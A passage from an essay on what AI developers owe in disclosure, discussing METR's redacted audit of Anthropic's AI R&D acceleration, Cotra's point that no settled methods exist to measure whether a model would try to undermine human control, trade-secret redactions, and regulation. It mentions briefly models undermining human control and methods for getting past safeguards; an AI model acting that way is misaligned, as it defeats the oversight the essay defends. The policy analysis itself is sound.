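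An audit can go further than publication because the auditor can see information withheld from the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. That is its reason for giving evaluators such as METR access from inside the company.

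An early result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's own contribution to the research was the most likely reason. It also concluded that the company's August public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

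In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have made this correction, because METR relied on a private version and other unpublished data.

The public still cannot check METR's work. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions, to say that redactions had occurred and to describe in general terms what was missing. Readers can therefore see how much they have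 to take on trust, which is better than not knowing.

How much this matters depends on how clearly the evidence points one way. An auditor checks a company's books against agreed standards, and another auditor would probably reach the same result. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nothing comparable exists for the risk of losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could verify. She concludes that researchers can't develop such standards if they have to rely on other people's opaque judgement.

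METR's experience supports Cotra's argument. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Chan and Huamani mention disagreements within its team. An outside researcher with the same evidence might have reached a different estimate and explained why. Cotra's argument means that audits are a poor substitute for publication while auditing methods are still in dispute. It doesn't require publishing everything, since a company could describe how it measured a danger without explaining how to cause it.

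METR was also there by invitation. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but companies give it access and free use of their models, and could withdraw both. A regulator with legal powers does not need an invitation, and neither does an auditor under a law like Illinois's. Regulators can also compel a company to fix what they find. But few governments employ many people who could interpret a leading company's internal data. A regulator might therefore do best to demand the access and hire evaluators like METR to use it.

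The right combination is easier to find for an ordinary lending model. A rejected applicant gets the reasons for the decision, the regulator gets the data it needs to check for discrimination, and the public gets an outline of the rule and the test results. None of them needs the source code, although an inspector might.

### What can limit the duty, and who should judge

Developers give several reasons for withholding information, but each justifies less secrecy than they sometimes suggest. The risk of misuse is a reason not to publish a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, or the details of a test in which the model gave instructions for making a weapon. It does not justify withholding those details from a regulator with secure premises, or hiding that the model failed the test.

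Security limits access more broadly, because a thief could bribe or trick anyone who can reach a model's parameters, so each additional person adds risk. But a developer can usually let inspectors study the model on the developer's own machines without giving them a copy. The risk is a strong reason not to give the parameters to thousands of customers, but a much weaker reason not to admit a few vetted inspectors.

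Explaining one person's result can compromise other people's privacy. The expert in CK's case wanted her to see a year of other people's scores, and in a small town she might have recognised some of them. The court addressed this by sending other people's data to an authority or a judge, who can check the comparison without showing it to her.

Companies cite trade secrets more readily than any other reason for withholding information, and it is the reason that most needs an outside judge. European law defines a trade secret partly by its commercial value, so calling something a secret shows only that disclosure would cost the company money. That loss matters, especially if competitors could copy years of work. But it is strange to let a company sell judgements about people and then treat its method as too valuable for those people to question. The Houston judge's remedy, which was to stop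 using the secret scores, avoids this conflict.

Small developers face a different problem, because many costs of disclosure do not shrink with the size of the company. A $500,000 audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but half the revenue of one that earns $1 million. This is a good reason for the American states to exempt small companies from reports about catastrophic risks, since few of them can afford to build the most powerful models, but not from explaining decisions. A firm of ten people can sell software that screens a hundred thousand tenants, and each refusal matters as much to the tenant as if a large company had sold it. Small firms can also reduce the burden by selling models simple enough to read.

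These drawbacks are real, and existing arrangements differ on who weighs them. Anthropic decided what to remove from METR's assessment, and METR could only report that Anthropic had removed material. California lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years. The Court of Justice held that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to an authority or a court, which decides how much the person requesting it may see. It therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

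The European arrangement is the fairest, because a company should not make the final decision on whether its own interests outweigh someone else's. But it is slow: an Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later judges were still working out what the agency had to tell her about a €10 phone contract. California's approach is quicker and could be nearly as fair if someone regularly compared the redacted versions with the full ones.

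Anthropic's reason for its redactions shows why an independent judge matters. Withholding evidence that would help other developers move faster may make the world safer, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. Outsiders, and perhaps Anthropic itself, can't tell which of these considerations led to the redactions.

### What governments owe

Someone has to judge whether companies have met the duty, and only governments can give that judge the power to compel them. A developer that publishes its methods while its rivals keep theirs secret may lose business. It cannot solve that problem alone, but a government rule that binds all developers removes most of the disadvantage. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects that companies hide most.

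Governments are also deployers, as they were in Washington's schools and Australia's welfare offices. A public body that buys a model can require the supplier by contract to help with explanations, and it has little excuse not to, since it usually writes the terms. But a government that uses a system has its own reasons to hide the system's faults, so the body that rules on secrecy should be independent of the department that bought the system.

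A developer still has this duty when its government does nothing. The argument from dependence applies as soon as the developer sells a model for lending, and the people whom a dangerous model threatens need to know about it whether or not a legislature has acted. Without a law, fulfilling the duty may cost more for a company acting alone, and a developer with no regulator to receive sensitive evidence has to find someone else, as Anthropic did with METR.

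### Why the law does not settle the moral question

The AI Act's legal duty on developers does not establish that they have a moral one. Legislators compromise, copy one another and respond to lobbying, and they can require disclosures that help nobody. New York gives developers three days to report an incident that California lets them report in fifteen, though their moral duty is the same in both states. At most, such laws are evidence that many people think something is owed, and that dividing the work between developers and deployers is practical.

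A company that obeys the law has not necessarily done all it should. A borrower has the same interest in knowing why a bank refused her whether the decision was fully automated or an official followed a machine's recommendation, but the GDPR treats the two cases differently. A developer with $499 million in revenue may build a model as dangerous as one from a company just above New York's revenue threshold. A company can also satisfy a law that requires a safety framework by publishing one too vague for anyone to hold the company to it.

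Some moral duties should also stay outside the law. A developer may have a moral duty to tell its customers about its doubts, but a law requiring it to disclose every doubt might lead its staff to stop writing them down. Legislators have to consider how a rule will work when lawyers draft the answers, but someone asking only what honesty requires can ignore that.

Yet a law can change what people morally ought to do by making a vague duty definite. Before New York set a deadline, developers could reasonably disagree about how soon to report an incident. Once officials plan around the 72-hour deadline, a company that takes two weeks lets them down, even if two weeks would have been defensible before. Postponing a law, however, does not excuse every developer from acting sooner. The EU gave developers of credit models sixteen more months, which is fair to those that need to redesign their products.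 But the delay does not morally justify a developer in withholding information it already has and its bank customers need.
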